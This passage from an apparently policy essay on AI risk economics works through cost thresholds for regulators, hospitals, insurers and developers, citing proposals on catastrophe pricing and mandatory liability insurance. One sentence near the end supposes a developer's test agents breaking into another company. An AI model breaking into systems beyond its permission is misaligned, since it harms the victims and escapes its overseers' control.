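| Regulator: inspect a developer | $500,000 | $50 million | 1% |
| Regulator: suspend a model for 18 days | $360 million | $3 billion | 12% |
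| Developer: take test agents offline | $2 million | $200 million | 1% |
| Developer: delay a release by two weeks | $100 million | $400 million | 25% |

If the hospital has a 5% chance of a serious medication error this year, it should restrict the agent to low-risk drugs but not hire the pharmacist. However, the case for the restriction depends on how many errors it would prevent. In the table, the restriction is worth its cost if the chance of an error is above 2%, assuming it prevents half of a $2 million loss. If it prevents only 15% of the loss, that threshold rises to 6.7%, and the restriction is no longer worth its cost. The hospital can afford the restriction, but it needs somebody to measure how well it works.

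The insurer is in a better position because it can easily change its prices. A premium of $130,000 is profitable if the chance of a $5 million claim is 2%. If the chance is 4%, the insurer should charge more or turn the customer away. It can do this without knowing how to make the agent safer, but it needs a forecast accurate enough to distinguish a 2% risk from a 4% one. That is a demanding standard when even a threefold error could take decades to detect.

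Even without that forecast, an insurer can work out how large its losses could be. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Suppose an insurer covers 200 hospitals for $5 million each, and all of them use the same AI agent. One fault could then produce claims of up to $1 billion in a week. The insurer can learn this from its own list of policies and limit how many customers using the same model it covers. The exercise gives the size of the loss but not its probability, so a bulletin would still be useful for estimating how likely the loss is.

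Insurers could also give hospitals a reason to act. If a pharmacist's check halves the chance of a claim from 2% to 1%, the insurer expects to pay $50,000 less and can pass on some of the savings as a discount. It would then have claims records from hospitals with and without the check, which is the evidence the hospitals lack. Gabriel Weil proposes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that governments require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have their own money at stake when they assess a risk.

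For a regulator, inspecting is a much smaller step than suspending. By the table's figures, a 3% chance of serious harm would justify an inspection but not a suspension, so a regulator that could only suspend would have to overreact or do nothing. The Fable order looks like an example, since officials used a sweeping export rule when a short, documented inspection might have settled whether the bypass was dangerous. California's regulators will have the opposite problem if they receive alarming reports but lack the staff to check them.

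The developer can also take its test agents offline, a precaution worth taking once the probability of harm exceeds just 1%. It does not have to wait for customers, insurers or a court, and it usually knows about a problem before anyone else does. If it believes its agents have a 10% chance of breaking into another company, it should disconnect them out of self-interest alone.

Delaying a release is different because much of the harm would fall on other people. The $400 million in the table is only what the delay would save the developer, for example in lawsuits and lost customers. If the delay would also save everyone else $1.6 billion, the threshold for society as a whole is $100 million ÷ $2 billion, or 5%. At a 10% chance of harm, the delay is worth it for society but not for the developer, even if everyone accepts the bulletin's numbers.
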